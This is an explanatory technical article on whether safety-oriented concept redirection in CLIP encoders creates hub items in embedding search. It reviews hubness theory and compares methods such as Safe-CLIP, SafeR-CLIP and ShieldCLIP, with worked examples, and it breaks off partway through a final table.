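# Does concept redirection create hubs in embedding spaces?

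## Embedding search, hubs and concept redirection

Concept redirection is a way to make image-and-text models safer by retraining the encoder, the neural network that turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar embeddings. Redirection changes the encoder so that harmful inputs get embeddings at or near those of harmless ones, and a search for a violent scene then returns a peaceful one. It is usually applied to CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI used for image search, classification and generation.

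Many uses of CLIP depend on finding an item's nearest neighbours, the stored items whose embeddings are closest to its own. In many collections, a few items, called hubs, are neighbours of a great many others, often without resembling them. Hubs make search worse because they displace better matches. One might expect redirection to create hubs because it moves many embeddings to where other embeddings already lie.

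### How CLIP compares images and texts

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, so one can compare a photograph directly with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a text. Training raised the similarity of the N real pairs and lowered that of the other N² − N combinations.

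Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which depends only on how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings x and y, it is x · y / (|x| |y|), the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical directions give 1 and directions at right angles give 0. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the division is unnecessary.

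In embedding search, the query is the item one searches with, and the gallery is the set of stored items. For example, the query might be a caption and the gallery a collection of photographs. The system embeds the caption, computes its cosine similarity to every photograph's embedding, and ranks the photographs from most to least similar. The first k photographs are the query's k nearest neighbours. A common measure of retrieval performance is R@1, the share of queries whose correct item ranks first.

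Zero-shot classification sorts images into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. It uses the same step with a different gallery. Radford and colleagues write one sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and embed all of these class prompts. The image is now the query. CLIP computes its similarity to each prompt, converts the similarities into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged, and picks the class with the nearest prompt. The best CLIP model of 2021 correctly classified 76.2% of the images in ImageNet, a large test of object recognition, this way.

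A hub in a gallery of class prompts is a class that attracts images belonging to other classes. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) call the concentration of a classifier's predictions on a few classes "prediction-level hubness". They distinguish it from hubness among neighbours in the embedding space, although it is based on a familiar count, the number of images that have a given prompt as their nearest neighbour. A high count for the "dog" prompt is not a fault if most of the images show dogs.

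### Counting neighbours by hand

The k-occurrence of a gallery item is the number of queries that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Take an invented gallery of five photographs and five captions as queries, each caption describing one of the photographs, and let k be 2. Suppose the search returns these lists:

| Caption (query) | Nearest photograph | Second nearest |
|---|---|---|
| a busy market | market | bicycle |
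| a bicycle against a wall | bicycle | market |
| fruit on a kitchen table | table | market |
| a dog on a lead | market | dog |
| an old wooden boat | market | table |

The market photograph appears five times, the bicycle and the table twice each, the dog once and the boat never. Five queries with two places each make ten places for five photographs, so the average k-occurrence is 2 however good the search is. The market photograph is a hub, a gallery item whose k-occurrence is far above the average. The boat is an antihub, an item in no query's list, and is missing even from the list for its own caption. R@1 is 60% here, and both errors rank the market photograph first.

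How far above the average an item must be to count as a hub is a matter of convention. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) uses a cut-off of more than twice the mean for one purpose and the top 5% of the gallery for another.

Hubness is how unevenly the k-occurrences are spread over the whole gallery, and it can be measured without a cut-off. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measures it by skewness, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing preserves the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a few very high counts make the skewness positive. In the example, the deviations are 3, 0, 0, −1 and −2. Their cubes average 3.6 and the cube of the standard deviation is about 4.69, so the skewness is 0.77. Counts of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would give a skewness of zero.

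Five items can never produce a skewness above 1.5, but large collections can go much higher. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points, spread uniformly, and looked at the five nearest neighbours of each. With three coordinates per point the skewness was 0.12, and with a hundred coordinates it was 5.4. (In their definition every point serves both as a query and as a gallery item. In image-and-text search the queries come from the other medium, but the counting is the same.)

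Ordinary CLIP already has hubs. Alomari and colleagues examined 21 versions of it on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, with k set to 10. The median skewness was 1.88 for photographs when captions were the queries, and 3.32 for captions when photographs were the queries. In one of OpenAI's versions, 41% of the failed searches for a photograph landed on a hub, by the top-5% definition. A redirected encoder will almost certainly have hubs too, so only an increase over the encoder it started from needs explaining.

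### Where hubs came to light

Hubs got their name in research on music recommendation. In *Improving Timbre Similarity*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2004) tested programs for finding similar-sounding songs on a collection of 350 titles. One mistake placed a calm folk song by Joni Mitchell among the ten nearest neighbours of a Jimi Hendrix track. The same folk song appeared in 57 of the 350 top-ten lists, while the average song appeared in 10. In *A scale-free distribution of false positives*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2007) reported a larger test, with 15,460 titles and lists of a hundred neighbours. One song by the French rock band Noir Désir was a close neighbour of 4,090 others, more than a quarter of the collection.

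These two researchers called an item a hub only if it was often a near neighbour of other items and those matches were wrong. They noted that a Beatles song might correctly be close to most 1960s pop music. The later definition drops the requirement that the matches be wrong and uses only k-occurrence, the number of times an item appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. This makes hubs easier to measure, but a high k-occurrence does not by itself prove an error.

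A 1998 study of speaker recognition had already identified a similar effect in "wolves", people whose voices are easily mistaken for those of others. Radovanović and colleagues brought such scattered observations together. They found that k-occurrences were skewed towards high values in most of 50 real data sets, from gene measurements to film reviews, and linked the effect to the high dimensionality of the data.

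Hubs do harm because the k-occurrences in a gallery add up to a fixed total, k times the number of queries, so every place a hub takes is lost to another item. A music service with strong hubs recommends the same songs repeatedly and never recommends its antihubs. When neighbours also supply labels, as in nearest-neighbour classification, hubs can spread their labels too widely while the information in antihubs goes unused, as Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019) point out in *scikit-hubness*, which describes their software for detecting and reducing hubs.

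Hubs still appeared with better encoders. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) examined four text-to-video search systems, including one that was then the best available on its benchmark. Each system returned a few videos extremely often and never returned some others.

### Redirection in one example

Consider the caption "a handgun beside some fruit on a kitchen table". CLIP would normally place it near pictures that contain a gun. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, want the retrained text encoder to treat it like "fruit on a kitchen table" instead. They write the aim as

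T(t\*) ≈ T(c(t\*)) ≈ T₀(c(t\*)),

where t\* is the harmful caption, c(t\*) is the same caption without its harmful content, T₀ is the original text encoder and T the retrained one. The left-hand part requires that the handgun make no difference to the new encoder. The right-hand part requires that the harmless caption stay where the old encoder put it, so that other programs built on CLIP's embeddings continue to work. A matching condition applies to images. Weapons are one of twenty categories of content that Poppi and colleagues count as unsafe; others are violence, nudity and drug use.

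Concept redirection moves a harmful input towards a harmless embedding, called its redirection target. Target reuse is the number of harmful inputs that share a target. Suppose that three different handgun captions all have "fruit on a kitchen table" as their target, that redirection works perfectly, and that all three join the five captions in the earlier table. Each of them returns the photograph of the table first and the market second. The table photograph's k-occurrence rises from 2 to 5 and the market's from 5 to 8, while the average rises only from 2 to 3.2. The table photograph, whose k-occurrence used to be average, is now in the lists of five queries out of eight. Redirecting many inputs to a few targets may therefore turn the items near those targets into hubs.

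In the same example, the five harmless captions return exactly the same lists as before, so a user who never mentions guns would notice no change. A hub that forms only because many redirected queries return it is a much smaller problem than one that starts appearing in harmless searches, but a count over all queries together does not distinguish the two. Skewness falls from 0.77 to 0.57 even though results concentrate on the table photograph, because two photographs are now returned more often than the rest, instead of one. Skewness alone would therefore not reveal this concentration.

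Concept redirection also does not necessarily send many inputs to few places. Poppi and colleagues pair each harmful caption with the harmless caption from which a language model generated it. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the most similar harmless caption in the whole data set, so one harmless caption can be paired with many harmful ones.

### What would count as evidence

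Training objectives, the formulas that training optimizes, specify where an encoder should put harmful inputs and whether targets can repeat. They do not show where inputs end up, since training may fall short of the objective or disturb harmless embeddings. Hubness theory describes which arrangements of embeddings produce skewed nearest-neighbor counts, but its assumptions may not hold for a real encoder. Together, the objectives and the theory support only a prediction about whether concept redirection creates hubs.

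Benchmarks have been run on real redirected encoders, but they report scores such as R@1 and classification accuracy, which can fall for many reasons. Yousaf and colleagues, for instance, attribute much of the lost zero-shot accuracy in Safe-CLIP to rigid and poorly matched targets. Hubs may be part of how those targets lower accuracy, or they may be unrelated. Trials of remedies are also ambiguous. If a correction for hubs improves a redirected encoder, the hubs may have come from the redirection, but they could just as easily have been in CLIP from the start.

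Showing that redirection causes hubs requires a controlled experiment. It would count k-occurrences for the same queries and gallery in three encoders: the original, the redirected one, and a safe-only control, which is the original fine-tuned on the harmless data alone. The control is needed because further training can rearrange neighbours even without redirection. A more thorough experiment would also vary how often targets are reused and check whether the hubs grow with reuse.

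Sato and colleagues studied a related problem, methods that bring CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, and their work suggests how much the design matters. For one method, which shifts all the embeddings of a medium by a fixed amount, they could calculate which classes should gain predictions and then test the mechanism by intervening on it. For methods that retrain the encoder, they found that accuracy tends to fall as predictions concentrate, a result they describe as correlational. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published count of k-occurrences in an encoder redirected for safety, with or without a control, so for now any answer has to combine predictions with indirect evidence.

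## How redirection methods choose their targets

The three handgun captions in the example all had the same redirection target, so their results concentrated on one photograph. Whether real methods share targets depends mostly on their training objectives. Some methods give each harmful caption a separate target, while others give a single target to everything that mentions a concept.

### A separate target for each harmful item

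Safe-CLIP is trained on ViSU ("Visual Safe-Unsafe"), a dataset that Poppi and colleagues built for it. Each entry has a harmless photograph, its caption, a harmful rewrite of that caption, and a harmful image. The photographs and their captions come from COCO. To write the harmful captions, the team tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked pairs of sentences, then had it add content from a randomly chosen category, such as violence or theft, to each COCO caption. An image generator made the harmful images from the rewritten captions. Poppi and colleagues report 165,000 entries, while Yousaf and colleagues, who used ViSU for SafeR-CLIP, report 169,000.

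Each harmful caption's target is the harmless caption it was made from, so targets can repeat only if the same harmless caption or photograph appears in several entries.

Training changes the text encoder T and the image encoder V, and keeps frozen copies of the originals, T₀ and V₀, for reference. It minimizes a weighted sum of four losses, two for redirection and two for preservation. The first redirection loss works across the two media. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the new embedding of harmful caption i and the old embedding of harmless photograph j. For a batch of N entries, the part of the loss that concerns captions is

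−(1/N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ],

where τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The first fraction compares harmful caption i with every harmless photograph in the batch and is large when the caption is closest to its own. The second compares photograph i with every harmful caption in the batch. A matching expression pairs harmful images with harmless captions. Losses of this kind are called contrastive, because they compare a correct pair with incorrect ones, and CLIP's original training used one too.

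The second fraction discourages hubs. Suppose a batch has two entries, τ is 0.1, and the first harmful caption belongs with photograph A and the second with photograph B. If both captions have a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, the loss is 1.51. If the second caption instead has a similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B, so that each caption is closest to its own photograph, the loss falls to 0.63.

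But this pressure is weak except against the very largest hubs, because Safe-CLIP's batches hold only 128 entries. If a photograph wrongly attracted 1% of all harmful captions, a typical batch containing it would include one or two of them. A photograph that attracted 100 captions would still be an enormous hub, since the average is one, but fewer than one in ten of its batches would include any of those captions.

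The second redirection loss makes no comparisons. It is

−(1/N) Σᵢ [ cos(T(tᵢ\*), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ\*), V₀(vᵢ)) ],

where tᵢ and vᵢ are the harmless caption and photograph of entry i, and the asterisks mark their harmful counterparts. It pulls each harmful caption towards the old embedding of its harmless version, and does the same for images.

The preservation losses have the same two forms but apply to harmless inputs. One pulls each harmless caption and photograph towards its own old embedding. The other is contrastive and keeps harmless captions close to their photographs. Poppi et al. and Yousaf et al. each trained an encoder with these two losses alone as a safe-only control.

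Embeddings can stay near their old positions and still lose their old neighbours. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about losses that match each harmless prompt to its old embedding separately. An embedding with a similarity of 0.95 to its old position has turned by about 18 degrees. Two embeddings that were 40 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.77, could each turn that much and end up anywhere from 4 to 76 degrees apart. Hubs could therefore form among harmless items even if no two harmful inputs shared a target.

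Many of ViSU's targets are also poor matches for the harmful captions they are paired with. Yousaf and colleagues found a caption about a gun on a table next to a child paired with a harmless one about a cake next to some fruit. Another entry pairs a man stealing from a cash register with a snowboarder in mid-air. Nothing about a cash register suggests a snowboarder, so an encoder cannot learn a general rule from such pairs.

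When a caption's target is unpredictable, the second redirection loss favors an embedding between the possible targets. Suppose a harmful caption could equally well be paired with either of two harmless captions whose similarity to each other is 0.2. An embedding placed exactly on one of them has an average similarity of 0.6 to the two, while one placed halfway between them has a similarity of 0.77 to both. With thousands of possible targets, the best position is close to their average, and many harmful captions could end up there even though each is assigned its own target. This is only a prediction from the formula, and the contrastive loss opposes this effect.

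### The most similar harmless caption

SafeR-CLIP replaces the badly fitting targets. For each harmful caption tᵢ\*, Yousaf and colleagues compute

cos(T₀(tᵢ\*), T₀(tⱼ))

for every harmless caption tⱼ in the dataset and take the one with the highest value. That caption and its photograph become the new targets for the harmful caption and its image. In the gun example, the choice falls on a caption about a kid sitting at a table with some food. The team makes all the choices before training, using the original encoder.

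The published rule does not limit how many times the same caption can be a target. The number of times a harmless caption is a target is its k-occurrence, with the harmful captions as queries, the harmless captions as the gallery, and k equal to 1. Any harmless caption that is already a hub for these queries in the original CLIP will therefore be the target for many of them. We cannot infer how common this is from the hubs that Alomari and colleagues found in CLIP, because they counted neighbours between captions and photographs, not between captions and other captions.

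ViSU has as many harmful captions as harmless ones, so each harmless caption is chosen as a target once on average. If the choices were random, then with the roughly 159,000 entries that Yousaf and colleagues list for training, about 37% of the harmless captions would never be chosen and the most popular one would be chosen about eight times. Counts much higher than eight would show that hubs had become targets. Anyone with the dataset and the original encoder could check this without training anything, but there seems to be no published count.

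How often targets are reused may depend on how closely the paired captions match. When a harmful caption still resembles the caption it was made from, that caption may well be its nearest neighbour, and reuse stays low. Badly matched pairs are more worrying, such as the several ViSU captions about burglary and shoplifting whose partners are about baseball, snowboarding or umbrellas. If COCO has only a few captions that resemble a robbery in a shop, many of these harmful captions could end up with the same few targets.

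SafeR-CLIP also changes the contrastive redirection loss. In Safe-CLIP, every other harmless item in the batch counts as a wrong answer, even if it would make a perfectly good replacement. If the caption about the kid and the food happened to be in the same batch as the gun caption, training would push the two apart. SafeR-CLIP's relative loss compares only two things. For a harmful image vᵢ\* it is

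log( 1 + exp( cos(V(vᵢ\*), T₀(tᵢ\*)) − cos(V(vᵢ\*), T₀(t̂ᵢ)) ) ),

averaged over the batch, where t̂ᵢ is the chosen harmless caption. If the image is as similar to its old harmful caption as to the harmless one, the loss is 0.69. If it is more similar to the harmless one by 0.3, the loss is 0.55. A mirrored version applies to harmful captions.

Dropping the other items from the comparison protects good alternatives, but it also removes the penalty for crowding. Each term in the redirection loss depends only on one harmful item and its own two reference points, so a thousand harmful images that share a target can reach the same loss as a thousand with separate targets. SafeR-CLIP's selection rule allows targets to be reused, and its redirection loss does not discourage this. Its preservation losses, which are the same as Safe-CLIP's, still keep harmless captions and photographs apart from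 one another.

Training also proceeds in stages over nine epochs, or passes through the data. The first epoch uses only pairs whose captions are already similar, the second adds moderately similar pairs, and the rest use all pairs. This schedule changes how often each pull toward a target occurs, but not the target itself.

Yousaf and colleagues tried several variations, some of which would be useful for studying hubs. One replaces the closest caption with the average of the two or three closest. Two harmful captions then share an exact target only if they have the same set of neighbours, so exact repeats should become rarer. But averaging also cancels out some of what makes each caption distinctive, so the targets move towards the middle of the harmless captions. This variation redirected harmful queries somewhat less accurately.

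A second variation uses JINA-CLIP instead of the original CLIP to choose the targets. Different encoders can have different hubs, so the two models could reuse targets quite differently, while the training losses stay the same. Yousaf and colleagues compared the accuracy of the resulting encoders and found that CLIP's own choices did slightly better overall. Comparing the encoders' k-occurrences would come closer to testing whether reuse matters.

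The same team built a test set, NSFWCaps, with better-matched pairs. They started from the captions of NoCaps, a collection with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO, and had a language model insert something harmful while changing as little else as possible. For example, it added a handgun beside a vase of white flowers on a table. Filtering reduced about 4,500 entries to the best 1,000. The harmless and harmful captions have an average JINA-CLIP similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU. Each harmful caption has one clearly suitable photograph, so a perfect redirected encoder would rank every harmless photograph first exactly once. Any strong concentration of results on a few photographs would therefore be due to the encoder rather than the test set.

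### Redirecting only what is harmful

Both methods assume that everything on the generated side of ViSU is harmful. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Safe-CLIP, found that this is often wrong. An image generator can produce an ordinary office from a caption about fraud, or a disturbing picture of surgery from an innocent caption about an operating room.

Their new dataset, ViSUv2, has 195,000 entries based on photographs from COCO and a similar collection, Flickr30k. It covers 28 categories of harm instead of 20. The main difference from ViSU is that each generated caption and each generated image has its own safety label:

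| | Safe image | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe caption** | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| **Unsafe caption** | 30.5% | 52.3% |

Only about half of the generated pairs are harmful in both parts. About 161,000 captions and 118,000 images count as unsafe. Under its assumption, Safe-CLIP would redirect all 195,000 of each, including about 34,000 captions and 77,000 images that needed no correction. Each of these mistakes moves one harmless item onto another, such as the ordinary office onto whatever photograph the entry started from. This crowds the harmless part of the embedding space without improving safety.

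The labels come from a language model and two image classifiers, so they are imperfect. When people checked 1,000 generated pairs, they agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. The method will still redirect some harmless items, but far fewer than if it treated every generated item as harmful.

ShieldCLIP's objective has five terms, and the labels determine which apply. The first keeps real captions and photographs close to their old embeddings, as in Safe-CLIP, and the second does the same for generated items labelled safe. The third pulls each unsafe caption or image towards the old embedding of its real counterpart, so the target again comes from the same entry.

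The other two terms are contrastive. In a mixed pair, an unsafe caption also moves towards the old embedding of its safe generated image, or an unsafe image towards its safe generated caption. The harmful item then has two targets, both specific to its entry. If both parts are unsafe, the last term keeps the caption and image similar to each other and different from the other unsafe pairs in the batch. That should help prevent harmful inputs from clustering as they move. These two terms have the largest weights in the final version, 0.25 each compared with 0.1 for the others.

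One of the team's experiments suggests that separate targets are not enough without such comparisons. They trained a version using only cosine losses, which pull items towards their targets without comparing them with anything else. When the query was a harmful caption, the top result was never a harmful image, but when the query was a harmful image, the top result was always a harmful caption. This could happen if one harmful caption were the top result for every harmful image, or if thousands of different captions were each the top result for one image. Counting k-occurrences could distinguish these cases, but Poppi and colleagues report only the share of harmful results.

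### One target for a whole concept

Methods for image generators can reuse targets much more heavily. Many of them aim to erase a concept, so that a prompt that mentions it produces something else. For example, SPM trains a small added component to align the unwanted concept with a chosen "anchor" concept, according to *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025). Prompts for the unwanted concept should then produce the anchor. If the designers use the empty prompt as the anchor, which specifies no particular content, even unrelated concepts can share a target.

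Prompts that share an anchor can still have different embeddings. If the anchor for "gun" is "umbrella", a prompt for a gun on a beach is redirected to an umbrella on a beach, and a prompt for a gun in a kitchen is redirected to an umbrella in a kitchen. The two prompts would have different nearest neighbours in a photo collection, although photos of umbrellas would turn up more often overall. All the prompts would have the same embedding only if training matched the embedding of each whole prompt to that of the anchor.

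Whether redirection can create hubs also depends on which part of the system it changes. SPM adds its component to the image generator, which does not search for nearest neighbours. The component cannot create hubs in a photo search that uses the original CLIP. The same kind of anchor in a text encoder could create hubs in a search that uses that encoder.

Distorting Embedding Space, or DES, does change the text encoder. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, say that it moves harmful prompts towards "carefully calculated safe embedding regions". Yousaf and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on image generators, describe the destination as "a distant safe anchor", which sounds like a single point. But the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) gives the loss for harmful prompts as

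(1/B) Σᵢ ( 1 − cos(ẽᵤ,ᵢ, êₛ,ᵢ) ),

where B is the number of prompts in a batch, ẽᵤ,ᵢ is the new embedding of harmful prompt i and êₛ,ᵢ is its safe target. The target carries the index i, so each prompt can have a different one. Another term in the objective keeps harmless prompts in place, and a third deals with nudity specifically.

On this evidence, DES should not count as a method with one shared target. It is still unclear how often DES reuses targets, since the index allows different prompts to have different targets but doesn't require it. For example, if "distant" means that DES picks the least similar safe prompt from a pool, many harmful prompts could easily get the same one. Like SafeR-CLIP's relative loss, the formula above contains no comparison between prompts that would discourage such reuse.

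### Methods without a harmless target

Two other methods for making CLIP safer do not train it to map harmful inputs to the embeddings of harmless ones. They are useful for comparison because hubs in their encoders would need a different explanation.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) introduces HySAC, which keeps harmful and harmless content apart so that the encoder can still recognize harm. It uses hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with general things near the centre and specific ones further out. HySAC treats harmful content as a more specific version of harmless content. The intended order from the centre outwards is harmless captions, harmless images, harmful captions and harmful images.

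Two kinds of loss produce this arrangement. Contrastive losses bring the captions and images of each entry together, including harmful captions with harmless images. Entailment losses enforce the order by using each harmless image to define a cone that opens away from the centre. The image's harmful caption should lie inside this cone, so the loss is zero within the permitted angle and grows as the caption moves outside it. A harmful item therefore stays near its own harmless counterpart without taking over its position.

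Redirection happens only at search time, and only if the operator wants it. HySAC moves the query q towards a central point r, called the root, and stops at

q\* = r + τₓ (q − r) / |q − r|,

where τₓ is a distance based on the average for the desired kind of content, such as harmless captions. All queries move towards the same root, but each keeps its own direction, so they do not arrive at the same point. They do get closer to one another. By this formula, halving every query's distance from the root also halves the straight-line distances between them. Harmless items near the centre could then become neighbours of many redirected queries, even though no harmful input has a harmless target.

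Unsafe Weights Manipulation requires no training. In *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (2025), D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues look for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that matter most for harmful content. They run harmful and harmless examples through each encoder and estimate how much information flows through every weight. They score each weight by dividing its harmful estimate by its harmless one. In each layer, they select the smallest group of weights that accounts for a set share of the total score and reverse their signs.

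This procedure does not specify where harmful inputs should end up, so target reuse does not apply to it. The edit may also change the neighbours of harmless inputs, because the same weights process them. Any hubs that appeared would be a side effect of the edit.

### Expected target reuse

The following table lists the reuse that one would expect from each objective.

| Method | Where a harmful input should go | Expected target reuse |
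|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | To the harmless caption and photograph in its own ViSU entry | About one input per target |
| SafeR-CLIP | To the most similar harmless caption in the dataset, and its photograph | One on average, with no upper limit |
| SafeR-CLIP with averaging | To the average of the two or three most similar captions | Fewer exact repeats, but more central targets |
| ShieldCLIP | To its real counterpart and, in mixed pairs, also to its safe generated partner | About one input per target |
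| SPM | To an anchor chosen for the concept | High for the concept, though whole prompts can still differ |
| DES | To a calculated safe embedding | Unclear; each prompt can have its own |
| HySAC | Outside its harmless counterpart in training; optionally towards the root in a search | No shared harmless target |
| Unsafe Weights Manipulation | Nowhere in particular | Not applicable |

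## What hubness theory predicts for redirected embeddings

CLIP had hubs before anyone assigned it redirection targets. The reasons for those hubs also determine where a redirected encoder could gain new ones.

### Why central points become hubs

An item near the middle of the data has a head start in every search. Let c be the average of the query embeddings. The average squared distance from a gallery item a to the queries is

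|a − c|² + V,

where V depends on how widely the queries are spread and is the same for every item. The closer an item is to c, the closer it is to the queries on average. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, proved that this holds for data of any distribution. (They used the same points as queries and gallery, but the formula only needs c to be the average of the queries.)

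Being nearer the centre makes a point a hub only if the space also has enough dimensions. Consider 10,000 random points in three dimensions, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical point is 2.2 away from the others on average, but its nearest neighbour is only about 0.1 away. Only points right beside it could enter its nearest-neighbour list, so their small differences in distance from the centre hardly matter. In a hundred dimensions, the average distance is 14.1 and even the nearest neighbour is about 11 away. Any of the points could then enter the list, and being slightly nearer the centre can determine which ones do.

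The difference comes from the concentration of distances. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and a sum of many independent terms varies little relative to its size. For two of these random points, the standard deviation of the distance is 42% of the mean in three dimensions and 7% in a hundred. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) reports the same decline in synthetic data from seven distributions, with between 2 and 10,000 dimensions. The skewness of the k-occurrences rose with the number of dimensions.

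Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, use Pythagoras's theorem to explain why points near the centre tend to be nearest neighbours of other points. In high dimensions, two random points usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so the squared distance between x and y is roughly |x|² + |y|², where |x| and |y| are their distances from the centre. For a given query x, |x| is the same for every candidate y, so the candidates with the smallest |y| tend to be nearest. In a hundred dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre. A point at 8.6, which is two standard deviations closer in, is on average 13.1 from the others instead of 14.1. This advantage of 1.0 compares with about 0.6 in three dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, the advantage keeps growing as more are added.

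Removing this advantage should remove the hubs, and it does in simple data. Hara and colleagues generated 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions and measured a skewness of 2.83. For each pair of points, they then subtracted both points' squared distances to the centre from the squared distance between them, which makes every item equally close to the queries on average. The skewness fell to 0.38. *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (Suzuki, Hara and colleagues, 2013) had earlier applied a similar idea to dot-product similarities.

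Real data usually form clusters. In most of the 50 data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, a point's k-occurrence correlated more strongly with its distance from the nearest cluster centre than with its distance from the overall mean. In one data set, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.11 respectively. A photo collection could therefore have one hub among its beach scenes and another among its kitchens.

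### Dimension or uneven density

Researchers disagree about whether high dimensionality or uneven density is the underlying cause of hubness. Radovanović and colleagues emphasised dimensionality, particularly intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. Across their data sets, skewness correlated at 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. They also shuffled each coordinate's values among the points, which breaks the links between coordinates and so raises the intrinsic dimension. In one data set, this increased the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49.

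Low and others argued in 2013 that hubs are caused by a density gradient, meaning points are more crowded in some places than in others. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side, so points in the densest regions appear in more neighbour lists. Salvy and colleagues tested this with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions. Hubs appeared near the centre when the points formed a bell-shaped cloud, but there were none when the points were scattered evenly over the surface of a sphere, even though the number of dimensions was the same.

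Uneven density also needs many dimensions to produce hubs. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side, however crowded the middle is. The limit is 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space, and it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hara and colleagues therefore treat both conditions as necessary, since many dimensions allow hubs to form and uneven density determines which points become hubs. Consistent with this, Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs in bell-shaped data compared by cosine similarity, where no direction is more central than any other.

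A cube evenly filled with points has strong hubs in high dimensions, even though its density is constant inside. The density drops to zero at the faces, however, and in high dimensions almost every point is close to a face. Points near a face have neighbours only further in.

CLIP's embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, which has no edges. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that points spread evenly over a sphere have an average of zero and no density gradient, so no point is more likely than another to become a hub. A useful encoder cannot spread its embeddings this way, because similar things have to be close together. Neural networks also tend to crowd their embeddings into a small part of the space, which *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as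 a reason for hubs in image-and-text search.

Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, counted how often search programs visited each stored embedding as they followed links between embeddings to find neighbours. With ordinary distance, the visits became more skewed as dimensions were added. With cosine similarity, they were not dramatically skewed even at 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions. But a search can visit an item without including it in the final list of neighbours. Some of the data were also random vectors from a bell curve centred on zero, for which theory predicts no hubs under cosine similarity. The hubs that Alomari and colleagues counted in CLIP are more relevant here, and they formed under cosine similarity.

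Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in five widely used encoders, four for images and one, CLAP, for sound. With k set to 5, they compared the k-occurrences of the most frequent 1% of items with the average and counted antihubs. The ranges in the table cover four image collections.

| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | k-occurrence of the top 1%, relative to the average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
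| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 times | 10–14% |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 times | 20–28% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 times | 20–26% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 times | 20–31% |
| CLAP | 1,024 | 4.9 times | 9% |

Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average, and fewer than 1% of items would be antihubs. VGG16 and DINOv3 produce embeddings of the same length, yet VGG16 had the stronger hubs in three of the four collections. Placing all embeddings on a sphere by scaling them to length 1, as CLIP does, weakened hubs but did not remove them. The average figure for the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 6.0, and the share of antihubs fell from 20% to 12%. CLIP was not among the encoders tested, and the counts come from comparing images with images or sounds with sounds.

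Concept redirection does not change the length of the embeddings, so if it adds hubs, it must do so by moving the queries or the gallery items. The two have very different effects.

### When harmful queries move

Suppose a search system has 10,000 queries and 10,000 gallery items, k is 10, and every item has a k-occurrence of exactly 10. Redirection then gives 500 harmful queries the same embedding, so they all return the same ten items near the target. If the harmful queries' old results were evenly spread, the other 9,500 queries still give every item a k-occurrence of 9.5. The ten items near the target gain 500 more, for a total of 509.5 each. The skewness of the k-occurrence distribution rises from 0 to about 32.

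The result depends on how the harmful queries are distributed:

| Harmful queries | Items that gain | Their new k-occurrence | All other items | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at one target | 10 | 509.5 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| 500 scattered around one target, sharing 100 results evenly | 100 | 59.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
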